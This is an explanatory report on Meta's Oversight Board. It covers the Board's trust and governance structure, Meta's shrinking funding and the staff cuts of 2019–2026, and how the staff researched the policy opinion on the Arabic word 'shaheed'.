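# Meta's Oversight Board: its staff, its research and its questions to Meta

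## The Oversight Board, its trust and its staff

The Oversight Board is a body outside Meta that reviews the company's decisions about what stays on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A user who has lost an appeal inside Meta can appeal to the Board, and if the Board accepts the case, Meta must follow its ruling on that post. Meta proposed the idea in November 2018, arguing that a company should not decide so many questions of free expression and safety alone. It published the Charter, the Board's founding document, in September 2019. The Board opened for appeals in October 2020 and issued its first five decisions in January 2021, four of them against Meta.

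The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* describes an institution with three parts. The Members, who include academics, former judges and civil society leaders, decide the cases and work part-time. The Trust holds Meta's money, and its trustees oversee the operation. The Administration is the full-time staff who research and draft for the Members. A limited company, Oversight Board LLC, employs the staff and hires the Members as independent contractors.

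Part-time Members cannot investigate a company of Meta's size by themselves. Much of what they know when they rule comes from the staff and from Meta's answers to written questions, so it matters who controls the staff and their funding.

### The Trust and the company

Meta created and funded the Trust, which makes it the settlor. The Oversight Board (2025) publishes the current trust agreement, which the trustees restated in June 2025 and amended that December. The Trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot simply take its money back. Meta may swap the Trust's assets for others of equal value, a power included so that Meta counts as the assets' owner for US income tax. A corporate trustee, which is a bank or trust company, holds the fund and pays out on instruction.

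The individual trustees, who now number six, give most of the instructions. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists the lawyer Stephen Neal as chair; the others include Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School. The Trust owns the company outright. The six trustees guard the fund that supports the company and automatically serve as its managers.

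The Oversight Board's June 2025 Bylaws, its detailed operating rules, rank its governing documents by which prevails in a conflict: the trust agreement, the company agreement, the Charter, then the Bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025). The two agreements, which cover money and management, therefore override the Charter, which defines the Board's authority over content. The trustees need Meta's consent to amend the trust agreement. Amending the Charter requires Meta's consent and the approval of a majority of the trustees and a majority of the Members.

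The table shows who appoints, pays and can remove whom. The rows on Members and the Director follow the company agreement as amended up to August 2023 (Oversight Board, 2023). The trustees restated the agreement in June 2025.

| | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Meta | The Trust | Meta, by directing a trustee to resign in set periods |
| Members | The Board and Meta select; the managers formally appoint | The company | The managers, for failing the duties of the post, with the trustees' consent |
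| Director of the Administration | The managers, after consulting the co-chairs | The company | The managers, with or without cause |

The consent in the second row is a thin check, since the trustees and the managers are the same six people.

Meta has gained more power to remove trustees. Under the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), Meta could direct a trustee to resign without giving a reason only during a six-month window around the end of a term. It could also remove a trustee who faced a formal accusation of serious misconduct. The current agreement keeps a window in the last six months of a term and adds another at the start of each renewed term. The December 2025 amendment appears to have lengthened the second window from six months to twelve. If so, Meta can direct a trustee on a renewed three-year term to resign without giving a reason during 18 of the 36 months.

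None of this lets Meta interfere in individual cases. The trust agreement makes it a "vital role" of the trustees to protect the Members' independent judgment, and the 2023 company agreement barred the managers from interfering in the choice or outcome of particular cases. But Meta largely controls the terms on which the people who protect that judgment hold office. The Board's independence looks well protected in any single ruling, but a good deal less secure for the institution as a whole.

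### How someone becomes a Member

In *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (2019), Brent Harris, then Meta's director of governance, set out the company's plan for choosing the Board's Members. Meta would first offer places to a few co-chairs, the Members who lead the Board. The co-chairs would then join Meta in choosing the rest, up to a planned 40, and the trustees would formally appoint everyone. Outside firms would help find and interview candidates and screen them for conflicts of interest, such as past employment at Facebook or a large shareholding in it. Harris wrote that the Board itself would later lead the process.

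That handover had not happened by the end of 2021. The Oversight Board's *Board Member Candidate Privacy Notice*, last revised in December 2021, says that Meta "currently has an active role in the screening and selection process". Meta and the Board together recommended candidates to the trustees, and Meta was to withdraw "in due course". Because of its age, the notice is weak evidence of Meta's role today. Under the company agreement of August 2023, the Board and Meta still selected Members together, though that clause may have been carried over from the original text. The agreement also required the managers to formally appoint Members within 30 days of their selection, which suggests that the real choice was made before the appointment.

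*Oversight Board Leadership Update*, by Carozza and San Martín, gives a later and different account of how co-chairs are chosen. It announced that Khaled Mansour had become a co-chair after his fellow Members selected him and the trustees appointed him, and it mentions no role for Meta. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in all, and a co-chair can lead for at most six.

### The Administration

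The staff answer to a Director, currently Daniel Eriksson, who previously ran the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. Under the 2023 company agreement, the Members depended on staff they did not hire or pay. The co-chairs could interview candidates for Director and for senior staff posts, but had no vote or veto. The Director hired the senior staff after consulting the co-chairs, and could also buy outside research for the Members if the managers approved the payment.

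### From appeal to ruling

If Meta removes a user's post and rejects the user's appeal, the user can appeal to the Board. Since April 2021, users have also been able to appeal to have someone else's post taken down. Meta can refer cases itself. The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*, a third more than in 2023. Eight of them came from Meta. The Board issued 65 decisions that year: 32 standard decisions, two expedited decisions for urgent cases, and 31 summary decisions, which are short rulings on cases in which Meta had already conceded its mistake. That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals, or one for every 16,400 if the summary decisions are left out.

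The odds of selection are too low for the Board to work as a court of appeal for individual users. Instead, it looks for cases that represent many others. For example, when it noticed Meta removing numerous posts that mentioned Nazi figures without praising them, it took up one post with a Nazi quote to address the pattern.

The staff's first task is to sort the incoming appeals and prepare a shortlist. The Case Selection Committee, made up of five Members whom the Board rotates periodically, chooses cases from that list. Shortlisting alone can change the outcome of a case. Up to December 2021 the Board had shortlisted 130 cases, and in 51 of them Meta acknowledged that its original decision had been wrong. A case can also end at this stage if the user deletes the content. One user deleted a post about tweets by Malaysia's former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad, which left the Board with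 nothing to review.

The committee assigns each selected case to a panel of five Members. The Board posts a summary on its website and invites public comments. Staff gather research for the panel, and the Board sends Meta written questions, such as how a rule works internally or why a reviewer took the post down. Meta may decline to answer. The file also includes the user's statement and advice from outside experts.

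The panel then tests Meta's action against the company's content rules, its stated values and international human rights standards. The main human rights test comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and has three steps. The rule must be clear and accessible enough for users to follow, it must pursue a legitimate aim, and removing the post must have been necessary and proportionate, meaning the least intrusive way to reach that aim. Human rights standards can be enough to overturn a removal that followed Facebook's rules correctly. The Board did this in May 2021, in a case about protests in support of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

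Once the panel has reached a view, staff help to draft the decision. The draft goes to all the Members, and a majority must approve it before the Board can publish it. In 2021, the Board and Meta had 90 days from the assignment of a case to decide it and carry out the ruling, barring exceptional circumstances. Meta had seven days from publication to act on the ruling and 30 days (now 60) to reply to any recommendations. Staff on the Board's data team then check whether Meta has done what it promised.

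### What binds Meta and what does not

An Oversight Board decision determines whether a particular post is restored, removed or left as it is. Meta must comply, and by the Board's count it had carried out every decision up to the end of 2021. The legal commitment is weaker than the word "binding" suggests, because in the trust agreement Meta commits only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the Board's decisions on individual content.

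Most decisions that affect more than one post do so through recommendations, which Meta can reject as long as it replies publicly. A recommendation can matter far more than the ruling it comes with. The ruling on an altered video of President Biden covered only that video, but a recommendation in the same decision led Meta to start labelling AI-made or altered content across its platforms in May 2024.

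The Board made 48 recommendations in 2024, bringing the total since 2021 to 317. It counts 74% of them as implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, work that Meta already does. But as of August 2025, published information showed that Meta had fully implemented only 60 recommendations and partly implemented another 47. For 47 more, Meta reported that it had done the work, or already did it, but published nothing to show this.

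A policy advisory opinion examines a whole Meta policy or programme instead of a disputed post. The Board took on the first in June 2021, about the sharing of private home addresses. The only one of 2024 concerned Meta's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed". These opinions do not bind Meta, but they give the staff a much wider subject to research and the Board more reason to ask how Meta's systems work.

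### The co-chairs become managers

Until June 2025, the Members who decided cases had no vote in running the company. Under the agreement of August 2023, the co-chairs could attend the managers' meetings but did not count towards a quorum, and any one manager could have them leave the room "for any reason or no reason". Under the restated trust agreement of June 2025, each co-chair is automatically a "Special Manager" of the company for as long as they remain co-chair. Neal, writing as chair of the Trust in the annual report for 2024, described the change as creating "one unified space for strategy, budget and operations".

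There is a sensible case for giving the co-chairs a vote, because they know how much research a difficult case needs. Under the old rules they could ask for staff but not vote for them. The worry is that keeping Members away from the budget gave them one less reason to think about the company that supplies it. The co-chairs now share responsibility for an organisation that depends on Meta's next contribution, and they do so in a body automatically chaired by the trustee whom Meta has named to chair the Trust.

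The change is smaller than it may sound, because the co-chairs already had some involvement in financial matters. The 2023 agreement called for them to meet with Meta, the managers and the Director at least twice a year to discuss budgets and staffing projections, but not particular cases. The co-chairs have not gained control, either. The 2024 annual report names five co-chairs, and the departures that Carozza and San Martín later announced appear to leave three, against six trustees. The trust agreement leaves the Special Managers' powers to the company agreement, which therefore determines whether they can vote on the budget.

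The trust agreement bars Members from serving as trustees and gives only the six Individual Managers the power to direct the corporate trustee to send money to the company. The co-chairs can now help plan the staff's work, but they cannot release the money to pay for it.

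## Who pays for the staff, 2019–2026

The trustees can release only money already in the Trust, and Meta is the only known contributor. The size of the staff therefore depends on Meta's decisions about funding the Trust, which it has had to make every two or three years since 2019.

### What an irrevocable trust protects

Because the Trust is irrevocable, Meta cannot cancel it and take back what it has paid in. When the Oversight Board announced its second round of funding in July 2022, it also said that the trustees can spend Meta's contributions only on funding, managing and overseeing the Board's operation.

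If the Board publishes a ruling that Meta dislikes, Meta cannot take back the money the trustees hold. The staff still get paid the next month, and the trustees can plan around their balance. A review team inside Meta would lack this protection, because Meta could close it at any time.

But the protection covers only what Meta has paid in. How far a promise of later payments binds Meta depends on its wording, and when the promised money runs out, Meta decides whether to offer more. Some foundations avoid this problem with an endowment, a fund large enough for its investment returns to cover their costs. If the Board cost $30 million a year and an endowment earned 5%, the endowment would need to be about $600 million. On the lowest reading of the sources, the known contributions total about $323 million over seven years, and the Trust has been spending that money throughout.

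### Meta's contributions since 2019

Meta started the Trust in 2019 with $130 million and added $150 million in July 2022. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) described the second sum as a three-year commitment, which works out at $50 million a year. Meta announced it two months after withdrawing a request for the Board's advice on moderating content about Russia's war in Ukraine, a decision the Board had publicly called "disappointing".

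Meta's next contribution, in 2024, was $30 million to fund the Oversight Board through 2027, according to the Board's annual report for that year. The first report of a cut came in April 2026, when unnamed sources told the technology newsletter Platformer that Meta had significantly reduced its funding for the Board that year (*Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*).

In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* (28 May 2026), co-chair Paolo Carozza announced new money to secure the Board's operations through 2028. He gave no amount, and Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) noted that the Board had not disclosed one. CNA carried another version of the story that put the sum at $13 million.

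| Date | Money from Meta | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | Start of the Trust | Oversight Board |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years | Oversight Board; Axios for the period |
| 2024 | $30 million, or at least $30 million a year | Through 2027 | Oversight Board; Reuters for the higher figure |
| 2026, reported in April | A significant reduction, amount unknown | 2026, with more cuts signalled for 2027 and 2028 | Platformer, from unnamed sources |
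| May 2026 | $13 million | Through 2028 | CNA; Carozza for the period |

Since 2022, each funding announcement has left the Board with roughly two and a half to three years of funding, but the sum has been smaller each time. The later contributions added to whatever the Trust still held, so they do not show what the Board costs per year. Still, the $13 million from May 2026 extended the Board's funding by one year, and it is about a quarter of the yearly amount Meta committed in 2022.

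### Was it $30 million once, or every year?

Sources differ by a factor of three on the size of the 2024 commitment. Neal, the Trust's chair, wrote in the annual report of "a contribution of $30 million topping up the irrevocable trust". Reuters, citing a blog post by the Board, reported that Meta had committed to at least $30 million "allocated annually over the next three years", which would total at least $90 million. heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* also cited Reuters, but gave the total as at least $30 million.

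Both figures could be right if "allocated" referred to spending. In that case, Meta paid in $30 million, which, added to what the Trust already had, allowed the trustees to spend at least $30 million a year until the end of 2027. They would have needed about $60 million left over from the first two contributions. If Meta had by then paid in the full $280 million from those contributions, the Trust could have spent up to $220 million by the end of 2024, an average of $44 million a year over five years. That seems plausible, since the Administration did not finish hiring until 2022 and the early years presumably cost less.

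Alternatively, the $30 million may have been the first of three yearly payments. Platformer's account fits this better, because if Meta had paid everything in 2024, it is hard to see what funding it could have reduced in 2026. But the unnamed sources may have meant the Board's budget, which people easily confuse with the contributions that pay for it.

The $30 million is the safer figure for what Meta paid. Neal, the chairman, oversees the fund and had little reason to report only a third of Meta's renewed support when announcing it. The other $60 million remains unconfirmed. If Meta did promise it in yearly payments, the Trust's irrevocability protected each payment only after the Trust received it.

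### From 80 staff to 70

Neal reported in the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2022* that the Administration had finished hiring for all its teams. By then it had about 80 people in London, Washington and San Francisco, who spoke 40 languages between them.

The cuts began less than two years later. Recruiting News Network's *Meta's oversight body prepares to lay off workers* (2024), a long extract from a Washington Post report, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said the Board had told some employees in April 2024 that their jobs were at risk. Neal confirmed "targeted cuts", which he said would let the Board prioritize "the most impactful aspects of our work". Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company "remains committed to the Oversight Board".

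Neal also said he was fully confident that Meta would provide more funding, so the renewal had evidently not yet come through. When the Oversight Board named Eriksson as Director, ahead of his start in February 2025, co-chair Pamela San Martín said the Board had recently secured funding "for at least the next three years". According to the same announcement, the Board had 70 full-time employees.

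That is a net loss of about ten people, or one in eight. The number who lost their jobs may have been higher, if the Board hired others in the meantime. No later headcount is known, so any losses in 2026 cannot yet be measured.

The Board's own management made the cuts. Meta did not take money out of the Trust in 2024, and nothing suggests that it tried. Neal explained the cuts as a matter of priorities. That may be true, but trustees with a limited balance and no confirmed renewal also have good reason to cut early, because waiting until the money has nearly gone would mean dismissing far more people at once. An irrevocable trust can do little about this, because the risk is that Meta may not pay in more.

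### Decisions per member of staff

A smaller staff produced many more decisions. The table sets the published output for 2022 and 2024 against the nearest known headcounts.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 80 | 70 |
| Standard and expedited decisions | 12 | 34 |
| Summary decisions | 0 | 31 |
| All decisions per staff member | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Decisions per staff member, without summary decisions | 0.15 | 0.49 |
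| Policy advisory opinions | 2 | 1 |
| Recommendations | 91 | 48 |
| Recommendations per staff member | 1.14 | 0.69 |

The Board issued six times as many decisions per employee in 2024 as in 2022, partly because nearly half of the 2024 decisions were summary decisions, which it had not yet started to issue in 2022. Meta reversed itself in 32 cases that the Board was considering in 2022, almost exactly the number of summary decisions in 2024. Those cases would have been suitable for summary decisions, but none of the reversals counted as a decision.

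The Board and Meta also disagree on the number of summary decisions. Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* gives 19 for 2024, while the Board gives 31. Using Meta's count would lower the overall ratio to 0.76. They agree on the 32 standard and two expedited decisions, so the ratio without summary decisions is the better one to use, and it still more than tripled.

The headcounts exaggerate the rise somewhat. The Board was hiring during 2022, so it probably had fewer than 80 people for much of that year. It was losing staff during 2024, so it probably had more than 70. But even with 80 employees throughout 2024, the ratio excluding summary decisions would have been 0.43, nearly three times the 2022 figure.

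Recommendations per employee, by contrast, fell by about 40%. More than half of the 91 recommendations in 2022 came from that year's two policy advisory opinions, one of which dealt with cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for selected users. The count of decisions leaves out these opinions, though each can take far more research than a ruling. This is partly why the staff of 2022 appear unproductive when measured by decisions per employee.

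The ratio also gives equal weight to thoroughly and thinly researched decisions. The staff could double it by spending half as long on each case and sending Meta half as many questions. Some of the 70 employees, such as those on the data team, also had work other than researching cases. These figures can show only that the cuts of 2024 did not reduce the number of rulings. They don't measure whether the research behind each ruling became shallower, which matters more for oversight.

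### The negotiations of 2026

Platformer reported in April 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. The sources said that Meta had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, in addition to the 2026 reduction, and that the staff were expecting another round of layoffs. They also said that Meta had been referring cases and policy questions to the Board more slowly in the preceding months.

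The two sides were negotiating a compromise. One option was a break with Meta, in which the Trust would create a new body to do similar work for other technology platforms. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* also quoted Platformer as reporting that ending all funding was not Meta's "preferred option", but that it was unclear "what changes the board would have to make" to secure more funding.

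Those "changes" could matter more than the sum of money. Meta may only have wanted the Board to spend less, for example by renting a smaller office or publishing fewer white papers, as any donor with a tight budget might. But if it wanted a say in which subjects the Board took up, it was using the budget to get around the rules that protect individual cases. The published quotations don't show which kind of change was under discussion, and the whole account comes from unnamed sources.

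Carozza's announcement in May was much warmer. He credited Meta's leadership with supporting a level of independent scrutiny "that other companies have not yet embraced". He also said Meta had renewed its commitments to refer difficult cases, answer questions about them, ask for advisory opinions and respond publicly to recommendations. He did not mention the reported cuts or layoffs, or what would happen after 2028.

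His announcement is compatible with nearly everything Platformer had reported. The sources had said that funding might end after 2028, and the new money lasts through 2028. The reported slowdown in referrals is also compatible with Carozza's assurance that Meta would keep sending cases, because Meta referred only eight in 2024 and could send half as many without breaking that assurance.

The list of renewed commitments also shows how much the Board depends on Meta's goodwill. In addition to the money, Meta has agreed to keep answering the Board's questions. The Board needs both full answers and a paid research staff with time to study them, since either would be of limited use without the other.

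### The argument about a sole funder

A company that wants weaker oversight can pay in less at the next renewal instead of defying a ruling, which would be public and would break its own promise. The trustees then lay people off, and the remaining staff notice fewer patterns among the appeals, spend less time on each case, send fewer follow-up questions and check fewer of Meta's promises. Nobody has interfered with a case, Meta still obeys every ruling, and the Members are still free to say what they think, but they have less information to base it on.

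Outsiders would struggle to spot this, because there is nothing to publish about an investigation that never took place. Knowing Meta's motive would not help much either, since a cut shrinks the staff just as much whether Meta makes it to save money or to punish the Board. Platformer linked the reported cuts to shifting priorities and the cost of Meta's AI infrastructure, and that may be the full explanation.

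A sole funder might also influence the Board without cutting its funding. The Members and staff know roughly when the next renewal is due and who will decide it. The co-chairs now help plan the budget, so they would find it hard to forget that date. As it approaches, they might choose slightly safer cases or soften a paragraph without noticing.

The Board has nonetheless continued to rebuke Meta. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed several content rules without consulting the Board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* called the Board's initial response "muted". By April, however, the Board was sharply criticising Meta for making the changes "hastily", according to CNA. In March 2026, the month before Platformer's report, it warned that Community Notes, the user-written notes that replaced fact-checking in the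 United States, could "pose significant human rights risks" if Meta expanded them worldwide.

The Board continued to criticise Meta after the new funding. On 20 October 2026, less than five months after Carozza's announcement, the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement by its co-chairs about "recurring enforcement failures" in Meta's work on elections. Meta had removed the Instagram account of "No Kings", a US protest movement, ahead of the midterm elections. In Brazil, it had wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. The co-chairs said that Meta's own systems should have caught the first mistake and that a team of expert reviewers should have handled the second.

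After the Brazilian election of October 2022, the Board had asked Meta to develop a way of measuring how well its election work performs and to share the results. The co-chairs also complained that, four years after that election, Meta still published totals such as the number of accounts removed, but no measure of whether its enforcement worked.

This is fairly good evidence that Meta's funding has not silenced the Board. The warning of March 2026 is the strongest evidence, because it came in a year when Meta was reportedly cutting funding and probably while the two were already negotiating. The Board risked less with its other rebukes. When it criticised Meta in April 2025 it had funding through 2027, and by October 2026 it had funding through 2028.

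The rebukes are much weaker evidence that the Board can still investigate. The co-chairs wrote in October that "it remains unclear why" Meta had not restored the No Kings account more quickly, or why it had left the movement's accounts out of cross-check. A co-chair can condemn a mistake after reading about it in the news, but to explain it, somebody has to put detailed questions to Meta, compare its answers with earlier ones and notice what is missing. Layoffs threaten this work, and the Board could lose many of the people who do it while its public statements remain just as critical.

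In February 2025 the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, a network of more than 250 organisations and campaigners, urged the Board's Members to resign together. In its letter, quoted by Engadget, the coalition said the Board had "no real power" and was a curtain behind which Meta could hide its disregard for human rights. The co-chairs replied that they were examining how the changes affected their current cases, and that Meta would have to respond publicly to their recommendations.

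If the coalition is right, a small, inexpensive Board would suit Meta better than no Board. The events of 2026 are consistent with that, since Meta reportedly preferred not to end its funding and then paid $13 million for another year. They are equally consistent with Meta valuing the Board and wanting to spend less on it, and the staff would shrink in either case.

A second funder would make the Board less dependent on Meta, and the Board has wanted one for some time. In its annual report for 2022 it offered to explore partnerships with other companies, and by the end of 2024 the Trust had created a separate appeals body whose work, as Meta noted, extended beyond Meta's platforms. Carozza also offered in the announcement to share the Board's experience with AI developers. But new clients would not necessarily replace Meta's money, and Tech Brew pointed out that the Board would have to find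 its own funding if it broke with Meta completely. If it has not found another source of funding by the end of 2028, Meta alone will again decide how many people it can employ.

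## How the staff research a case: the opinion on the word “shaheed”

In March 2024 the Board published a policy advisory opinion that shows in some detail how the Administration spends its money. *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* concerns an Arabic word that English speakers usually translate as "martyr". Meta keeps a confidential list of people and organisations it considers dangerous, such as terrorists, hate groups and criminal gangs. Its rule was to remove every post that called anyone on the list "shaheed".

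To judge that rule, the staff had to learn how speakers of many languages use the word and how Meta's moderators and software treat it. They could study the word's use themselves, with outside help, but they depended almost entirely on Meta for information about its moderators and software.

### Meta's request

In its request of 8 February, Meta (2023) acknowledged that it assumed "shaheed" always meant "martyr" and always counted it as praise, so it removed even news reports about the funeral of someone on the list. It conceded that people also use the word for anyone who dies suddenly or in an accident. In 2020 it had consulted 44 outside experts and groups about a better rule, but had not settled on one.

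Meta gave the Board three options. The company could keep the ban. It could allow the word in news reports, academic debate and similar contexts, as long as the post contained no other praise and no "signal of violence", such as a picture of a weapon. Or it could stop considering context and remove a post only if it contained other praise or a signal of violence.

Meta estimated that "shaheed" led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, but admitted in a footnote that it had run no statistical analysis and was relying on feedback from its policy experts and reviewers. It had analysed two months of reviewed posts, from November 2021 to January 2022, and found that the word was the largest single category of removals under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. That claim is narrower, and the published request gives no percentage for it. The Board attributed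 the broader estimate to Meta in its opinion but stated it as fact in its annual report for 2024.

Meta also had no concrete data linking this use of the word to real-world violence. The Board published the request without its appendices, which contained personal information and unpublished research, so outsiders cannot check the studies behind the request.

### Comments and meetings

The Board accepted the request on 9 March 2023 and opened it to public comment. It asked for examples of how the ban affected journalists and human rights defenders, and for research on whether restricting praise of terrorists prevents attacks (Oversight Board, 2023). People could submit up to six pages, in languages including Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Bengali.

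Of the 101 comments that met the Board's terms, 72 came from the United States and Canada and 15 from the Middle East and North Africa. Only one came from Central and South Asia, although Meta's example of harmless use was Pakistani news reporting.

The comments disagreed. In its *Comment on Meta’s Approach to the Term “Shaheed”*, the Integrity Institute urged Meta to stop using the word as a moderation signal at all, because automated systems would learn to remove too much. The New Zealand government used the word's plural for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shootings, which shows that the word can be used without praising terrorists. CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, submitted its own data and feared that a looser rule would help terrorists spread propaganda. It later criticised the outcome in *Meta’s Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating Glorification of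 Violence*.

People choose whether to send comments, so the staff cannot treat the comments as a survey. The Board also held five roundtables. Three were regional (Southwest Asia and North Africa, Sub-Saharan Africa, and Southeast Asia), and the other two dealt with automated moderation and with counterterrorism and human rights. Even some of the national security and counterterrorism experts stressed the lack of evidence that the word causes violence. Others worried that leaving the word unmoderated would make terrorist groups seem normal and help them recruit.

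South Asia had no roundtable of its own, so neither the comments nor the meetings covered it well. The Board's paid experts may have filled that gap.

### What the Board bought from outside

The Board credited four outside organisations with helping on the opinion:

- A research institute based at the University of Gothenburg, which the Board did not name, draws on more than 50 social scientists and over 3,200 country experts.
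- Duco Advisors works on geopolitics, technology and the safety of online platforms.
- Memetica researches social media trends from open sources.
- Lionbridge Technologies supplied linguists. Its specialists cover more than 350 languages, far more than the Board's own staff speak.

Memetica studied posts that were still on Meta's platforms. It found that people widely used "shaheed" for those who died serving their country or a cause, and for unexpected victims of political violence or natural disaster. Most of this use had little to do with the people on Meta's list, who were the only people the ban covered. But the Board argued that a blanket ban also encourages mistakes about everyone else, because moderators and software learn to react to the word rather than the rest of the post.

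The Board was finalising the opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It paused publication to check whether its advice still held. Axios' *Meta's broad-brush ban on Islamic term harmed free speech, board rules* (2024) reported that the Board was also waiting to see whether Meta would change its policy in response to the attacks.

The Board commissioned another study, of more than 12,000 public posts using the word "shaheed". Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties in Gaza without mentioning any group or person on Meta's list.

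Researchers could see only public posts that Meta had left up. Meta was removing posts that used "shaheed" for members of Hamas, so the researchers would naturally find few of those. The study is good evidence that people had many innocent uses for the word during the war, but poor evidence of how many people used it to praise terrorists.

The Board recognised the problem and asked Meta about trends that outside researchers could not see. Meta replied that it had found no change in how people used or understood the word. This supported the study, but the Board could not check Meta's answer for itself.

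### Forty-one questions

The Board sent Meta 41 written questions, including follow-ups about the war and three about Meta's policy update of 29 December 2023. Meta answered 40 and partly answered one. It gave the Board its list of "Tier 1" entities, the most dangerous category, but withheld the lists for the two lower tiers, saying that its ban on praise did not apply to them.

Some of Meta's answers contained information that outside research would not have uncovered. The December update removed the only public example that hinted at the ban, a sentence calling a convicted terrorist a martyr. Meta told the Board that moderators still had instructions to remove such posts, though anyone comparing the old and new rules might have concluded that Meta had relaxed them.

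Meta also said that it had added fewer than 1,000 entities to its list in 2022 and had used its removal process fewer than ten times. A classifier, software that sorts posts into categories such as "violating" or "not violating", made the initial check of posts in Arabic.

Meta's answers on accuracy were much less useful. Meta said that it regularly audited its reviewers and software, but it tested accuracy across the whole policy, not for particular violations. Such an average can hide a serious problem with one word. If posts containing "shaheed" made up a tenth of all decisions and Meta got half of them wrong, its overall accuracy could still be 95%.

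The Board asked Meta to publish the precision and recall of its classifiers. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags. The staff cannot calculate either from public posts because they cannot see what Meta has removed.

| What the Board needed to know | Who could find out | What the Board learned |
|---|---|---|
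| What the word means in different places | Linguists, other experts and the public | It has many meanings, often unrelated to terrorism |
| How people use it in public posts | Commissioned researchers | Often for victims of war, violence or disaster |
| Who is on Meta's list | Meta | The Tier 1 names only |
| What Meta tells its moderators | Meta | The ban continued after its public example disappeared |
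| How often Meta wrongly removes the word | Meta | No error rate appears in the opinion |
| Whether the word leads to violence | Nobody had shown it | No research demonstrated a causal link |

### From research to recommendation

After the usual panel work and vote of the Members, the opinion appeared on 26 March 2024, more than a year after Meta's request.

The Board recommended something close to Meta's loosest option. It said Meta should remove a post calling a listed person "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to use or carry one, or a reference to an event on Meta's list, such as a terrorist attack. Meta had proposed six signals, but the Board judged the others too broad or unnecessary. It also wanted exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation to apply even when a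 signal was present.

The outside research supported the case against the ban, but it could not show what should replace it. Meta had told the Board that a system that first checked for a permitted context would be harder to build, need more human review and cause many more errors. The Board gave this claim considerable weight in preferring the looser option, though it had no way to test it.

A minority of Members disagreed. Some thought terrorist groups' use of the word to glorify killers was dangerous enough to justify the ban. Others pointed out that nobody had good data on the harm the word causes or on how many posts Meta wrongly removes, and preferred to err on the side of safety.

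The majority had the better argument, because Meta admitted removing harmless speech and nobody could show that the word caused violence. But a ban makes that link hard to study, because it removes the posts researchers would need to observe. Better data from Meta might have narrowed the disagreement.

Meta could test the proposed rule on real posts, which the Board could not do. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, its teams used a sample from countries where people often use the word. They found that the Board's three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech. On 2 July 2024 Meta agreed to implement the main recommendation in full. Its announcement gave no sample size or error rate for the test.

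Meta was less forthcoming about its systems. It agreed to explain how it adds names to its list but refused to publish regular totals, arguing that people could misinterpret them without the full list. It had begun to measure accuracy for separate types of violation, which would address one of the Board's complaints. However, it did not expect to share results by language or region. The digital rights group SMEX called Meta's response "far from satisfying" and wanted it to publish the whole list.

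### Who does which job

An ordinary case starts with the Case Selection Team. According to the Oversight Board's *Q4 2021 transparency report*, the team draws up a longlist of appeals using criteria from the Members on the Case Selection Committee, who then choose a shortlist. Meta's lawyers can exclude cases that are ineligible under the Bylaws. The team even depends on Meta for its software. In late 2021 it had to count roughly 288,000 appeals manually because the case management tool Meta had built could not count them properly.

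The "shaheed" opinion did not go through this stage, because Meta brought the question to the Board directly. The work fell to the staff who research policy, organise consultations and help the Members draft. The Board called some of them "content policy staff" in a job advertisement from April 2025. The advertised post was in communications, paid about £90,000 a year, and involved turning decisions into stories for the press, building relations with governments and civil society, and travelling with Members to events.

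The Administration's staff therefore handle the general work of choosing cases, framing questions, running consultations, and drafting and explaining the result. The Administration buys specialist knowledge of particular languages, countries and online trends as each case requires. This makes sense because a staff of about 70 could not include an expert on every country where Meta operates. But the staff still need to know enough to choose the right experts and notice when the experts' findings conflict.

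Meta employs people to handle its side of this exchange. Its job advertisement *Deputy Oversight Board Liaison* describes someone who investigates the Board's chosen cases within the company and explains Meta's reasoning. Another advertisement, *Partner Data Scientist, Governance*, asks for someone to prepare data on whether the Board's recommendations have worked. When the Board sends a question, a Meta employee with access to the company's systems does much of the investigating.

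### Checking whether Meta keeps its promises

The Board's data team takes over once Meta replies to a recommendation. Its head, Naomi Shiffman, previously built the academic research programme at CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *Naomi Shiffman*.

In its first year the Board recorded only whether Meta had agreed to a recommendation, and had no way of checking what Meta then did. *Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, describes how the Board set up an Implementation Committee in July 2021 and hired a team to collect evidence. Meta had sometimes answered a different question from the one the Board asked. When the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced all its rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, Meta described its work against COVID-19 misinformation.

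The Board now limits each recommendation to one change and states what would prove that Meta has made it. To prove it had carried out the main "shaheed" recommendation, Meta had to publicly update its rules. For the recommendation on moderators' instructions, Meta also had to show the Board the revised guidance.

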